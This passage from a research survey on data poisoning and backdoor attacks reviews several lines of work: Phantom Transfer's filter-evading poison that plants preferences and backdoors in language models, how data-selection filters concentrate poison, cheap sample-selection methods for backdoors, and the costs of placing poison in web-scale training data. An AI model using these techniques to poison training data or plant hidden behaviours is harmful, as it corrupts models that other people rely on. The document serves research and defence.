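where damage is the trained model's error on held-out data. Detectability is low when the poisoned points lie within the ordinary scatter around the line that fits the clean data. With α = 1, the attacker cares only about damage, and with α = 0.1, mostly about stealth. The study rescales both terms, because otherwise one of them swamps the other and the points jump abruptly from obvious outliers to ordinary-looking data.

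Stealthier attacks, which use lower values of α, do less damage when there is no defence but often do more when there is one. At α = 0.1, most of the defences left the model with a larger error than no defence. One of them, TRIM, repeatedly fits the model to the points with the smallest errors and ignores the rest. If the poisoned points lie within the normal scatter, TRIM discards clean points and keeps the poisoned ones. In one artificial example, it began to miss poisoned points once the poisoning rate reached around 24%, even though the researchers gave it the exact number of poisoned points.

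These attacks make all of a model's predictions worse and have no trigger. Many of the poisoning rates are also above 20%, which few backdoor attackers could reach. According to the study, such rates are realistic for sensors because thousands of identical devices can share a flaw, and compromising one more takes almost no extra effort. Such an attacker can use many weak, well-hidden poisoned points.

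### Poison that filters can't find

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) poisoned every sample in the dataset, each so slightly that no filter could pick it out. They instructed a language model to admire a target, such as the United Kingdom, and had it answer everyday prompts as briefly as possible. They then deleted every answer in which a word filter or another language model detected any hint of the target. One remaining sample converts 15 degrees Celsius to 59 degrees Fahrenheit.

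Other models fine-tuned on these answers still picked up the preference. When asked to name their favourites in various categories, they often named the target, while models trained on clean answers almost never did.

The team tested 11 defences that work on the data. The main filters flagged at most 6% of the poisoned samples, which is about the share of clean samples they flagged. Yet the same filters caught every poisoned sample in a conventional attack with a fixed trigger phrase. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 mini named the target after training on the filtered data.

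| Defence | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting a random 10% | 66% | 78% | 59% | 36% |
| Activation clustering | 56% | 64% | 49% | 30% |
| Spectral signatures | 72% | 78% | 65% | 36% |
| Language model told about the attack | 46% | 68% | 55% | 32% |
| Paraphrasing every answer | 32% | 24% | 22% | 52% |
| Classifier trained on the poison itself | 34% | 56% | 0% | 36% |

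The results for activation clustering and spectral signatures are weaker evidence than they seem. Both methods look for a poisoned minority within a clean class, and here there was no clean data to compare with. The researchers also used activations from a ready-made language model, while the original methods use the model trained on the poison. The failures of the language model that was given the target and the method, and of the trained classifier, are much stronger evidence. The classifier stopped only one of the four attacks, even though it had labelled examples of the poison, which real defenders would never have.

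Draganov and colleagues describe the effect of paraphrasing as marginal, which seems too pessimistic for GPT-4.1 mini, where paraphrasing cut the figure for Reagan from 78% to 24%. For the larger GPT-4.1, the same figure fell only from 80% to 60%.

In the audit formula, the poisoning rate is 100%, but the chance of recognising a poisoned sample is close to zero. In a follow-up post, *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, the team admit they can't point to the poison in the data even when they know the target. The samples looked harmless to the team, but they didn't formally test human reviewers.

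The poison is still detectable in principle. The trained classifier sorted samples into clean data and the four kinds of poison with about 30% accuracy, compared with 20% for guessing, so the samples contain a weak signal. Over thousands of samples, this signal might be enough to show that a dataset is poisoned, without showing which samples to delete.

Most of these experiments planted a permanent preference rather than a backdoor. The team also made a backdoored version, in which the model favours Catholicism mainly when the prompt mentions Reagan. Neither paraphrasing nor the informed language model stopped it. The reverse pairing worked much worse, so an attacker can't count on any given combination working.

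The attack also needs a large share of the data. Its success depended on the percentage of poisoned samples rather than their number, so 2,000 among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000. Souly and colleagues had found that the number matters instead for backdoors with a rare trigger. A commenter on the follow-up post suggested a plausible reason, that clean samples all weaken a preference that is always on but don't affect a rare trigger. The backdoor version used 25,000 poisoned samples out of 50,000. Generating that much text is cheap, but few attackers could get it into someone else's training set.

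### When quality filters concentrate poison

A filter can also make matters worse. Many teams that fine-tune language models collect more data than they need, score every record with an automatic selector and train only on the highest-scoring ones. *Characterizing and Defending Utility-Hijacking in Instruction-Tuning Data Selection* (Ren, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tests whether this removes poison. The poison in the results below is false facts unless stated otherwise, but the paper also tests needless refusals and insecure code. None of this poison has a trigger, so these are not backdoor attacks, but a backdoor's poisoned samples would have to get through the same selectors.

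They measure the enrichment factor E, which is the poisoned share of the selected records divided by the poisoned share of the whole pool. Suppose the pool has poisoning rate r, and the selector keeps a share Sₚ of the poisoned records and a share S_c of the clean ones. It then keeps r Sₚ + (1 − r)S_c of the pool in total, and r Sₚ of that is poison. Dividing the second quantity by the first, and then by r, gives

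E = Sₚ / (r Sₚ + (1 − r)S_c).

E is above 1 whenever the selector keeps a larger share of the poisoned records than of the clean ones, which concentrates the poison in the data it keeps.

For false facts, E was 3.64 with a selector called DEITA and 0.20 with another called AlpaGasus. If each selector kept 1,500 records from a pool of 10,000 that included 1,000 false ones, roughly the proportions used in the experiments, DEITA would keep 546 of the false records and AlpaGasus 30. A model trained on DEITA's selection lost about seven percentage points on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, compared with 0.3 points for AlpaGasus. The DEITA model's general knowledge score barely changed, so an owner who checked only that score would have missed the problem.

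Larger scoring models made the problem worse. When Ren and colleagues used them with a third selector, the enrichment of poisoned records rose from 2.84 to 7.04. When only 1% of the pool was poisoned, enrichment reached 10.78, so about 11% of the selected records were poisoned.

Much of this depends on attackers tailoring their records to the selector. For needless refusals, enrichment was only 1.21 without tailoring and 6.07 with it. A selector that resists one kind of poison also may not help with another. DEITA slightly diluted the refusals but concentrated insecure code by a factor of 6.67.

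For a backdoor, the number of poisoned samples that survive probably matters more than the enrichment factor. DEITA's selection in the example raises the poisoned share from 10% to 36%, but it also cuts the number of poisoned records almost in half. The higher concentration also helps a reviewer who can recognise the poison. A random check of 30 records has a 26% chance of finding some in a pool with 1% poison, and a 97% chance after selection with an enrichment factor of 10.78. The reviewer's time is therefore much better spent on the selected records than on the pool.

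Ren and colleagues also propose a defence that ranks every record with two selectors that tend to disagree, then uses the worse rank. This lowered enrichment from 3.59 to 0.67 for false facts and from 6.67 to zero for insecure code. For false facts, the defence kept 96% of the valuable clean records the original selector had chosen, while switching to the other selector would have kept only 51%.

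## The computing cost of choosing and updating samples

A filter defeats an attack if it leaves fewer poisoned samples than the backdoor needs. An attacker can respond by choosing samples more carefully, so that the backdoor needs fewer. Most published attacks pick samples at random, which requires no extra computation. Choosing them carefully requires more, because the attacker has to predict how much each sample would help to plant a backdoor in a model that hasn't been trained yet.

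The obvious way to choose which samples to poison is to train a trial model, called a proxy model, on some poisoned data and see how it responds to each sample. In 2022 and 2023, researchers reduced the computing this takes. A method from 2026 trains no model, and it outperformed the older methods in its inventors' tests.

### Samples that a model learns and forgets

The first selection method was based on an idea from ordinary training. In *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018) recorded each time a model misclassified a training example it had previously classified correctly, which they called a forgetting event. Models forgot some examples often and others never, and this pattern held across architectures. Using these records, they could leave out a significant fraction of the training set without losing accuracy.

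Xia, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks*, asked whether poisoned samples also differ in this way. In the running example, where the attacker wants the answer "dog", the number of forgetting events for a poisoned photograph x′ is

F(x′) = Σ 1[ fₛ(x′) = "dog" and fₛ₊₁(x′) ≠ "dog" ], summed from s = 1 to E − 1.

Here fₛ is the model after epoch s, E is the number of epochs, and the bracket equals 1 when both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. Suppose that over eight epochs the model labels a poisoned image of a horse as horse, dog, dog, horse, dog, horse, dog, dog. It switches from "dog" to something else twice, so F is 2. If the model labels the image "dog" from the second epoch onwards, F is 0. F is also 0 if the model never labels it "dog", so the count fails to separate samples the model learns early from samples it never learns.

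Xia and colleagues poisoned CIFAR-10 with a faint blended image, using five poisoned samples for every 100 clean ones. The model never forgot 66.1% of the poisoned samples, forgot 17.0% once and forgot 16.9% at least twice.

They then deleted poisoned samples in order, starting with the least forgotten, and measured the attack success rate (ASR) again. Deleting the first 40% barely changed the ASR, whereas deleting samples at random lowered it from the start. The ASR fell somewhat between 40% and 60%, then quickly past 60%, when they began to delete samples that the model had forgotten. The samples that the model never forgot, which made up the first 60%, therefore seem largely redundant, but the attack still needs some of them.

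### Filtering and updating

Xia and colleagues found that poisoning a very large number of samples in one trial and keeping those the model forgets most often doesn't work well. When they enlarged the poison set, the number of samples that the model forgot more than once stayed about the same. They think the trigger is so easy to learn that, with more examples of it, the model picks it up too quickly for differences between samples to show. A useful trial therefore needs a small poison set, which covers only a few of the candidates.

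Their filtering-and-updating strategy gets around this by testing one small set after another. For a poison set of 500 photographs, it works like this:

1. The attacker picks 500 photographs at random, adds the trigger to each and changes the label to "dog".
2. The attacker trains a proxy model from scratch on the clean data and these 500 samples, and counts the forgetting events for each sample.
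3. In the filtering step, the attacker drops the 250 samples with the fewest forgetting events.
4. In the updating step, the attacker draws 250 new photographs at random from all the candidates and poisons them.
5. The attacker repeats steps 2 to 4 until there have been ten rounds, and uses whatever is then in the pool.

"Updating" here means refilling the pool before the attacker releases anything, not changing samples that a victim has already downloaded.

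The search scores 500 photographs in the first round and 250 new ones in each of the other nine, for a total of only 2,750, or 5.5% of the CIFAR-10 training set. Because the last step is an update, half of the final poison set consists of random photographs that the attacker has never tested. *Explore the Effect of Data Selection on Poison Efficiency in Backdoor Attacks* (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up by much of the same team, shrank the replaced share from about half in the first round to a tenth in the last. Averaged over 16 training set-ups, this gave an ASR of 92.3%, compared with 91.6% for replacing half every time and 87.1% for random selection, which suggests that the untested half lowers the ASR only slightly.

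On CIFAR-10, the method from Xia and colleagues can match the ASR of random selection with about half to three quarters as many samples, when the proxy model has the same architecture and settings as the victim's. The comparison was demanding because they gave both methods the same computing time, which allowed 30 attempts at random selection and three runs of their method. They then compared the best run of each. When the victim's settings differed from the proxy's, their method needed 9% to 59% fewer samples across two datasets.

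Zhu and colleagues later got much weaker results from the same method. In 15 of their 35 comparisons on CIFAR-10, it did worse than random selection, though often by a tiny margin. When the trigger was a small patch and the poisoned images were all relabelled as a single class, its advantage never exceeded about two percentage points. It helped most with a clean-label attack, where it raised the ASR from 36% to 47% at the highest poisoning rate. Unlike the original tests, theirs kept the poisoning rate below 1%, used a larger network for the victim than for the proxy, and replaced the chosen clean photographs with poisoned ones, whereas Xia and colleagues had added the poisoned ones to an intact dataset. It isn't clear which of these differences mattered most. But an attacker who trains proxy models for ten rounds of 60 epochs can't rely on doing better than random selection.

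### Fewer epochs

Counting forgetting events takes long training runs, because a model has to learn a sample before it can forget it. It can forget a sample at most m/2 times in m epochs. With six epochs, no sample could be forgotten more than three times, so most samples would be tied.

In 2023, Wu, Han and colleagues, in *Computation and Data Efficient Backdoor Attacks*, replaced the count with a measurement that works after a few epochs. They call it the representation distance score:

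RD(x′) = ‖f(x′) − y′‖₂.

Here f(x′) is the list of probabilities the proxy model gives the classes, and y′ is a list with 1 for the target class and 0 for the others. Suppose the target class is dog, and the proxy gives one poisoned horse image 90% for dog and 10% for horse. The two lists differ by 0.1 in two places, so the distance is √(0.01 + 0.01), or about 0.14. If it gives another poisoned horse image 20% for dog and 80% for horse, the distance is √(0.64 + 0.64), or about 1.13.

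The attacker keeps the samples with the largest distances, on the reasoning that a sample the model gets badly wrong produces a large gradient and should therefore change the model more. The gradient sets how far and in which direction training moves the parameters. The distance is a rough substitute for the size of the gradient and is much easier to compute.

Wu, Han and colleagues kept the ten rounds of filtering and refilling, but with the distance score they trained each CIFAR-10 proxy for six epochs. They list 60 epochs in total for this search and 300 for one using forgetting events, so the distance score reduces training at least fivefold. (The caption to their CIFAR-10 results gives 50 epochs a round for forgetting events, which would make the total 500, and the original method used 600.) The two scores worked about equally well at the higher poisoning rates, and the distance score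 was better at the lowest rates. The researchers suggest that counts of forgetting events, which are whole numbers, are too coarse to separate similar candidates.

Training the proxy for longer uses more computing and can make the distance score less useful for choosing samples. When Wu, Han and colleagues trained it for more than 15 epochs, the samples they selected did worse than random ones. They argue that by then the model has fitted the influential samples, so their distances are too small to make them stand out.

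Zhu and colleagues reduced the cost in another way. The filtering method needs 60 epochs a round because it throws the proxy model away and starts again. They kept training the same one, and after each epoch they chose a new poison set from the whole dataset. Within each non-target class, they took the photographs with the largest values of

ℓ(f(x′), "dog") − ℓ(f(x), y).

The first term is large if the proxy doesn't yet classify the photograph as a dog when the trigger is present. The second is small if the proxy easily classifies the original correctly. The attacker therefore looks for photographs that are obviously horses or trucks to the proxy, even with the trigger added. The attacker trains the proxy to classify these as dogs when the trigger is present, then picks new ones that it gets wrong. This repeats for 15 epochs, and scoring all the candidates after each epoch adds to the computing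 time.

### Selection without a trial backdoor

All of these methods plant a backdoor in a proxy model, which can mislead the attacker if the victim trains differently. Li, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *A Proxy Attack-Free Strategy for Practically Improving the Poisoning Efficiency*, dropped the trial backdoor. They ran each photograph through an ordinary image model E, once with the trigger and once without, and compared the two sets of features:

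s = cos(E(x), E(x′)).

The cosine is 1 if the features point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. A high value means that the network still extracts horse-like features from the poisoned horse, although its label is now "dog". Li, Sun and colleagues reasoned that this mismatch makes the sample difficult and therefore useful.

They tested this by poisoning sets of 500 CIFAR-10 photographs. As they expected, the 500 with the highest similarity gave a much higher attack success rate than the 500 with the lowest. But both sets gave a lower success rate than 500 chosen at random.

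They attribute this to a lack of diversity. When they plotted the features of the whole dataset, the most similar photographs covered little of it. Many of these photographs presumably taught the model the same thing, so a large part of the poison set was wasted. Drawing 500 at random from the 5,000 most similar gave a higher ASR than drawing at random from the whole dataset. The final method therefore uses similarity to discard nine tenths of the candidates, then selects at random from those that remain.

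Li, Xia and colleagues found the same problem with a different score. They measured how much adding the trigger changes the gradient of the loss, to estimate how sharply the loss curves around a photograph. The 500 photographs with the lowest curvature did worse than random ones, and a random 500 from the lowest 5,000 did better. They used this score to narrow the candidates, which cut the filtering-and-updating search from 15 rounds to two.

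Li, Sun and colleagues tested their method on CIFAR-10 in 72 combinations of trigger, network and data augmentation (random changes to the training images, such as cropping). It gave a higher ASR than random selection in all 72, and a higher ASR than filtering and updating in 63. Selection took 17 seconds on one graphics processor with a ready-made feature extractor, or 562 seconds including the time to train the extractor, compared with 9,150 seconds for filtering and updating. On Tiny-ImageNet, a larger dataset, selection took 6,784 seconds (just under two hours) including training, and filtering and updating took 106,284 seconds (almost 30 hours).

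The method takes very little computing time if the attacker already has a suitable extractor, but training one accounts for 97% of the computing time on CIFAR-10.

The difference in computing time grows if the attacker tries more than one trigger. Li, Xia and colleagues found that a sample's usefulness depends on how it interacts with the trigger, so the attacker has to repeat the filtering search for each new trigger. The similarity method also needs new scores, but it can reuse the extractor. Trying ten triggers on CIFAR-10 would take about 25 hours with filtering and updating and 12 minutes with similarity.

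### Covering the dataset

The methods of 2022 and 2023 are now mostly of historical interest, at least for dirty-label attacks on images. In August 2026, Yang and colleagues published a method that doesn't score individual samples for difficulty or influence. To choose 20 photographs, it does the following:

1. The attacker runs every photograph outside the target class through a public image model and records its features.
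2. The k-means algorithm sorts these features into 20 clusters.
3. The attacker poisons the photograph nearest the centre of each cluster.

The aim is to make the poison set represent the whole pool of candidates. Yang and colleagues measure this with the coverage error

Δ₂ = (1/n) Σ minₛ ‖hᵢ − hₛ‖²,

where n is the number of candidates, hᵢ is the feature list of candidate i, and the minimum picks out the closest chosen photograph s. The error is low if most candidates have a chosen photograph nearby. Twenty nearly identical horses would leave the trucks and ships far from any chosen photograph, so the error would be high.

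The attacker trains no models and can select the photographs before choosing a trigger. The same 20 photographs work for any trigger, so changing it requires no further computation to select samples.

Yang and colleagues compared seven sample selection methods on three image datasets, testing a patch trigger and a blended trigger on each. The table gives the time each method took to select samples and its ASR averaged over the six combinations of dataset and trigger.

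| Selection method | Year | Time, CIFAR-10 | Time, Tiny-ImageNet | Average ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | – | under 1 s | under 1 s | 83.4% |
| Filtering and updating | 2022 | 3,542 s | 18,901 s | 87.6% |
| Distance score | 2023 | 354 s | 795 s | 91.1% |
| Similarity | 2023 | 43 s | 101 s | 88.2% |
| Fine detail in the image (high-frequency energy) | 2024 | 2 s | 8 s | 87.8% |
| Estimated influence on the backdoor | 2025 | 2,828 s | 21,329 s | 89.1% |
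| Coverage | 2026 | 21 s | 47 s | 96.3% |

The coverage method had the highest average ASR in all six combinations. Its lead over the next-best method ranged from 2.4 to 8.7 percentage points and averaged 4.6. It also hardly affected clean accuracy. The two slowest methods were far from the best, so these results give little evidence that more computing produces a better poison set.

The method's inventors ran these tests themselves and had to choose the settings for the rival methods, so the lead might be smaller in independent tests. The times also leave out the training of the public image model, which someone else had already done. An attacker whose data looks nothing like ordinary photographs might not find a suitable public model. But the choice of model made little difference on CIFAR-10, where the average ASR was at least 95.5% with each of five public models.

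Twenty random CIFAR-10 photographs with a patch gave an ASR of 81% here, but Zhu and colleagues got less than 2% from 54. Both groups used a dirty-label patch attack, so the difference probably comes from the particular patch or the training settings. This gap is far larger than the difference between any two selection methods. The collapse that Zhu and colleagues found below 108 images therefore can't apply to CIFAR-10 in general, and an attacker with a weak trigger would probably gain more from improving the trigger than from selecting samples.

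### When selection pays for itself

Selection saves money if the samples it saves would have cost more than the computing. If the search takes E epochs at a price of p each and saves k samples, the break-even cost per sample is

c = E × p / k.

If selection reduces the number of poisoned samples by 200 and an epoch costs $0.10, a 300-epoch search costs $30. It saves the attacker money only if each sample would have cost more than $0.15 to make and place. A 60-epoch search costs $6, which lowers that threshold to $0.03. The table applies the same assumptions to the other searches.

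| Search | Epochs | Computing cost | Break-even cost per sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering and updating, original settings | 600 | $60 | $0.30 |
| Filtering and updating, 30 epochs a round | 300 | $30 | $0.15 |
| Distance score | 60 | $6 | $0.03 |
| One proxy trained continuously | 15 | $1.50 | $0.0075 |

The last column assumes that every method saves 200 samples, so it shows only the effect of computing cost. The methods would actually save different numbers, and if one saved only 100, its break-even cost would double.

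Ten cents an epoch is also too high an estimate for CIFAR-10. The search that Li, Sun and colleagues timed took 9,150 seconds for 15 rounds of 70 epochs, or about 8.7 seconds an epoch. If renting the processor costs $2 an hour, an epoch costs about half a cent and the whole search about $5. If the search saves the attacker 200 samples, it breaks even when each sample costs 2.5 cents. On Tiny-ImageNet the same search would cost about $59 and break even at 30 cents a sample.

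Even 2.5 cents is well above the earlier estimate of 0.15 cents an image for LAION-400M, so an attacker with that kind of access would spend less by poisoning 200 more images. The coverage method takes 21 seconds, which costs about 1.2 cents at the same rental price. If it also saved 200 samples, it would break even at 0.006 cents a sample, so it would be worth using even with the cheapest samples.

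An attacker who settles on a trigger at the third attempt pays for three filtering searches, which raises the break-even cost in the first example from $0.15 to $0.45, while the coverage method's cost stays the same.

The calculation so far leaves out the value of staying hidden. By the audit formula, cutting the poison set from 500 photographs to 300 in a dataset of 50,000 lowers the chance that a 300-image audit finds a poisoned one from 95% to about 84%. If discovery would cost the attacker $1,000 in wasted work, the lower risk is worth about $115, or 58 cents for each sample saved, which is more than any of the break-even costs above. For an attacker who expects an audit, even the original 600-epoch search could make sense if it does save 200 samples.

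Selection is still expensive for language models, where the method proposed by Muhamed and colleagues needs a few hundred trial runs.

### What makes a set efficient

Researchers have offered three explanations for why some poison sets work better than others (difficulty, similarity and diversity), but none fits all of the results.

The argument for choosing difficult samples is clearest for clean-label attacks. As Wu, Sun and colleagues explain, a model is more likely to rely on the trigger when the photograph is hard to classify. In a 2023 study of clean-label attacks, Gao and colleagues measured difficulty by forgetting events, loss and gradient size. Forgetting events worked best, according to Li, Xia and colleagues.

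In a dirty-label attack, every poisoned sample has the wrong label, so all of them are hard to fit without the trigger. Differences in difficulty should therefore matter less, and the evidence is mixed. Deletion experiments by Xia and colleagues suggest that the samples models forget most often contribute most to the attack. But when Zhu and colleagues compared poison sets on CIFAR-10 at a low poisoning rate, models forgot the samples in the more effective sets less often. Their method also tended to pick photographs with distinctive features that are easy to remember.

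These findings may be compatible because "difficult" can mean two things. A clear photograph of a horse is easy to classify correctly but hard to classify as a dog. If it is labeled as a dog, the trigger is the only good evidence for that label, so a model that has learned the trigger may be unlikely to forget the sample. A blurred photograph could be repeatedly learned and forgotten for reasons unrelated to the trigger. None of these studies tested this explanation directly.

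Similarity between the clean and poisoned versions of a photograph works only as a filter, because high similarity doesn't guarantee an efficient sample. Li, Sun and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say that no one has yet found a single measure that rises with efficiency.

The 500 top-scoring samples can do worse than 500 random ones because they are less diverse. Muhamed and colleagues point out that scores for individual samples don't account for the possibility that two good samples are redundant or that two mediocre ones complement each other. A simple rule for spreading the samples can help, such as requiring an equal number of poisoned photographs from each class. When Zhu and colleagues dropped that requirement, the ASR of their patch attack fell from 75% to 71%.

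But more diversity isn't always better. On Tiny-ImageNet, the sets that Zhu and colleagues selected had more similar images within each class than the sets chosen by filtering and updating, but they worked better. Yang and colleagues also tried a version of their method that spreads the samples out as far as possible, so that even the most unusual candidate is fairly close to a chosen photograph. This uses up places in the set on unusual images, and the ASR was only about 51%, compared with 81% for random selection.

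Their control experiments on CIFAR-10 help to separate the possible causes. Each row adds one more feature of the full method to random selection.

| How the 20 photographs were chosen | ASR |
|---|---|
| At random | 81.2% |
| At random, with the same number from each class as in the full method | 87.4% |
| At random, one from each cluster | 90.9% |
| The photograph nearest the centre of each cluster | 98.3% |

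The mix of classes accounts for about six points. Xia and colleagues found no benefit from copying the class mix of their selected samples, but they used much larger poison sets. Twenty random photographs will miss, on average, almost one of the nine non-target classes, while several hundred are very unlikely to miss any.

Taking one photograph from each cluster adds another 3.5 points, and choosing the most central one adds 7.4. Each figure is an average of only five runs, so the exact split is uncertain. Still, choosing photographs that are typical of their neighbours seems to matter at least as much as choosing photographs that differ from one another. This also fits the distinctive, easily remembered photographs that Zhu and colleagues' method tended to select.

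If typical photographs are better, selecting the hardest ones is the wrong approach for dirty-label attacks. It might still be right for clean-label attacks, where a model can classify a typical photograph of a dog without the trigger. Yang and colleagues haven't tested their method on clean-label attacks.

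## The cost of knowledge, access and placement

The coverage method picks 20 photographs in 21 seconds, but only if the attacker already has the victim's training set. The attacker then has to get all 20 poisoned photographs back into that set. The computing time doesn't include obtaining the set or inserting the photographs, which are probably the hardest parts for many attackers.

### What an attacker may need to know

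Suciu and colleagues' FAIL framework sorts what an attacker knows and controls into four categories. *WAPP* (2026), a paper on web firewalls that learn their rules from live traffic, lists them as features, algorithm, instances and leverage. Features are the properties of a sample that the model uses. The algorithm includes the architecture and training settings, and the instances are the training samples, including those from other contributors. Leverage is the attacker's ability to change some features of a sample but not others.

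Published attacks require very different amounts of knowledge and access. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) notes that some require knowing the victim's architecture, while others require full access to a trained reference model and work only against models very similar to it.

Attackers can't obtain some of this information at all. A victim who downloads a public dataset may not choose an architecture until long after the attacker has finished, so the attacker has to guess, usually by training a proxy model with common settings.

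### When the proxy differs from the victim

Li and colleagues, who devised the similarity method, tested what happens when an attacker guesses the victim's settings wrong. They ran the filtering-and-updating search on CIFAR-10 with one proxy, a 16-layer network called VGG16, and kept the 500 samples it chose. They then used those samples to train victims with other settings. The table gives the ASR when the trigger is a faint image blended over the picture.

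| What differs from the proxy | Random | Filtering and updating | Gain over random (points) | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.7% | 91.1% | 8.4 | 88.3% |
| Architecture (ResNet18) | 85.5% | 93.2% | 7.7 | 93.1% |
| Optimiser (Adam) | 88.6% | 93.7% | 5.1 | 91.0% |
| No data augmentation | 79.5% | 86.1% | 6.6 | 85.6% |
| ResNet18 and no augmentation | 81.4% | 88.5% | 7.1 | 92.3% |

The search helps less when the proxy is wrong, but it still beat random selection in all 72 combinations of trigger, architecture and augmentation that the researchers tried.

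The gain also shrinks partly because random selection does better with some settings, which leaves less room for improvement. The search cut the share of failed triggers by roughly half in both cases, from 17.3% to 8.9% with matching settings and from 11.4% to 6.3% with the Adam optimiser.

A fairer test compares the search with an ideal version, in which the attacker knows the victim's settings and gives the proxy the same ones. Li and colleagues found that the ideal version nearly always did better, except against victims that closely resembled the proxy, such as a 13-layer version of the same network. They call the degradation significant, which seems a little strong for the numbers in the table. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack via Confidence-driven Sampling* (2023) reports a more favorable result for the attacker. Samples chosen with ResNet18 also worked well against VGG16, and 67% of the selected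 samples were the same for both networks.

Results for language models are worse for the attacker. Muhamed and colleagues optimised ten poison sets for one eight-billion-parameter model, then tried them on nine other models without repeating the search. For each model, they compared the best of the ten with the best of ten random sets. The optimised sets did better on six of the nine models for two planted behaviours, and on four of the nine for a third.

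That is 16 wins out of 27, and a fair coin would come up heads at least that often about one time in five. An outside attacker would also have to choose one of the ten sets to release without knowing which suits the victim. By their estimate, a search costs $75 to $150 in computing, so repeating it for nine possible victims would cost roughly $700 to $1,350.

Knowing which base model the victim will use helps an attacker a lot, even without access to its parameters. The same researchers fine-tuned Kimi-K2.5, a trillion-parameter model, through a paid interface that accepts training data and returns answers. After 200 trial runs, their chosen pair of poisoned examples had an attack success rate of 72%, compared with 46% for the best of 200 random pairs.

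Knowing the rest of the victim's data seems less useful. When Muhamed and colleagues gave their scoring model information about the clean training data, its choices barely improved for two behaviours and got slightly worse for the third. The amount of clean data and the training procedure affected the results far more. With twice as much clean data, the selected sets had an attack success rate of 0% when every update used the whole dataset, but up to 71% in individual runs when each update used a small batch.

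### Supplying a single class

*Wicked Oddities* studies a clean-label attack in which the victim collects each class from a different supplier and the attacker supplies only the target class. The attacker doesn't know the architecture, the training settings or any of the other classes.

Without data from the other classes, the attacker can't train a normal proxy model to find out which pictures are hard to classify. The method instead uses a public image model to find pictures that look unlike the rest of their class. The table gives the ASR after poisoning a tenth of the target class, with ResNet18 as the victim model.

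| Trigger | CIFAR-10, random | CIFAR-10, selected | Traffic signs, random | Traffic signs, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 45% | 92% | 6% | 8% |
| Faint blended image | 38% | 61% | 42% | 48% |
| Wave pattern | 61% | 85% | 48% | 56% |

On CIFAR-10, selection makes up for most of what the attacker doesn't know. With the patch, 250 selected pictures gave an ASR of 90%, twice the figure for 500 random ones. On traffic signs, the gains are small and the patch hardly works. The public model was trained on ordinary photographs, which look little like cropped road signs, and this may have led to a poor choice of pictures. But that can't fully explain the patch's failure, since it also failed with random pictures.

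The researchers also trained a proxy on the target class plus unrelated images. On CIFAR-10, this proxy took more computing than the public model and gave a lower ASR for all three triggers at this poisoning rate.

They also combined their selection method with Narcissus, which optimises its trigger to resemble the target class. With 25 poisoned CIFAR-10 images, the attack success rate was 13% when those images were easy, 56% when they were random and 90% when they were hard.

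How hard this attack is to carry out depends on how someone becomes a supplier. In a face-recognition system that asks users for photographs of themselves, every user is already a supplier. But if a single collector provides all the pictures of a rare plant, the attacker has to be that collector or break into their storage. The attacker is also easier to identify than in most attacks, because the backdoor's target is the supplier's own class and a victim who discovers it will suspect that supplier first.

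### An attack without the training data

*DFB* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2023) goes further and assumes the attacker knows only the name of one class. The attacker collects public images of that class and of other things and trains a network on them to produce a trigger. This attack is also clean-label.

The ASR was 98.8% with 50 poisoned images on CIFAR-10, 77.8% with 25 on Tiny-ImageNet, and 73.4% with 20 on TSRD, a small collection of traffic signs. Turner and colleagues' clean-label attack, which does use the training data, reached only 16.3%, 0.8% and 2.4% with the same numbers of images.

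These results probably overstate what an attacker with so little knowledge could achieve. For TSRD, the public images came from another collection of traffic signs, and an attacker with a more unusual target might find nothing so similar. One of the two versions of the attack also generates its triggers from images in the training set, so the claim to need no training data better fits the other version, which produced the figures above. Ma and colleagues also strengthen the trigger at test time, as Turner and colleagues did.

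Still, the attack and *Wicked Oddities* suggest that an attacker's lack of knowledge is a weak defence for common kinds of images. Attackers can use public models and pictures in place of much of what the victim keeps private.

### Getting samples into the dataset

Knowledge doesn't place a single sample. A rough formula for the cost of placement is

C_placement = F + nc / p.

F is the fixed cost of gaining access, n is the number of poisoned samples that must reach the training set, c is the cost of each attempt, and p is the chance that an attempt succeeds. Most backdoor papers in effect set F and c to zero and p to 1.

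For a trusted supplier, p is close to 1 and nearly all the cost is in F. An annotator also has to get hired first, but then c is negative, since the victim pays for each label. An annotator can change only labels, though, and those changes may be overruled. If three people label every photograph and the majority decides, one dishonest annotator can't outvote two honest ones.

An attacker who posts text on the open web has almost no fixed cost, but p can be tiny because the dataset's collectors have to visit the page, their software has to capture the text, and their filters have to keep it.

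#### Published estimates

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) made the first well-known estimate of the cost of poisoning training data in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*. They noted that a vast literature assumes the attacker can alter the training data, and they asked whether anyone could. The $60 estimate for LAION-400M is theirs. They also calculated that an attacker with $1,000 could have controlled between 0.02% and 0.79% of the images in each of ten datasets.

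These figures are out of date because they rest on prices and datasets from 2022, and some of the datasets have since added protection. The money also wouldn't have bought complete control of a sample, because in the captioned datasets the attacker could have changed the images but not the captions.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) give a newer estimate for language models in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. They estimate that text outsiders add to other people's web pages has a 0.13% chance of reaching the training corpus, by multiplying its chances of getting past each stage in between. An attacker would therefore need about 190,000 attempts to get 250 documents into the corpus. The researchers give a range of 100,000 to a million attempts and consider this feasible with automation.

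The researchers simulated the process instead of posting on real websites, so they may have missed some of the ways that websites block automated posts. Their figure comes from one openly published set of filters, and other developers may filter differently. The same analysis found that poison in online advertisements wouldn't reach the training data, because the crawler doesn't save the advertisements' text. An attacker who assumed that p was 1 could spend a lot of money on advertisements without poisoning any training data.

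#### Is filtering only a tax?

*TARE* (2026) argues that filters hardly matter. If a filter removes a share s of the poisoned documents, the attacker submits 1/(1 − s) times as many. An attacker who needs 250 documents without a filter would need 2,500 if the filter removes 90%, and 25,000 if it removes 99%. According to *TARE*, neither number is a barrier at web scale, because an extra document costs next to nothing.

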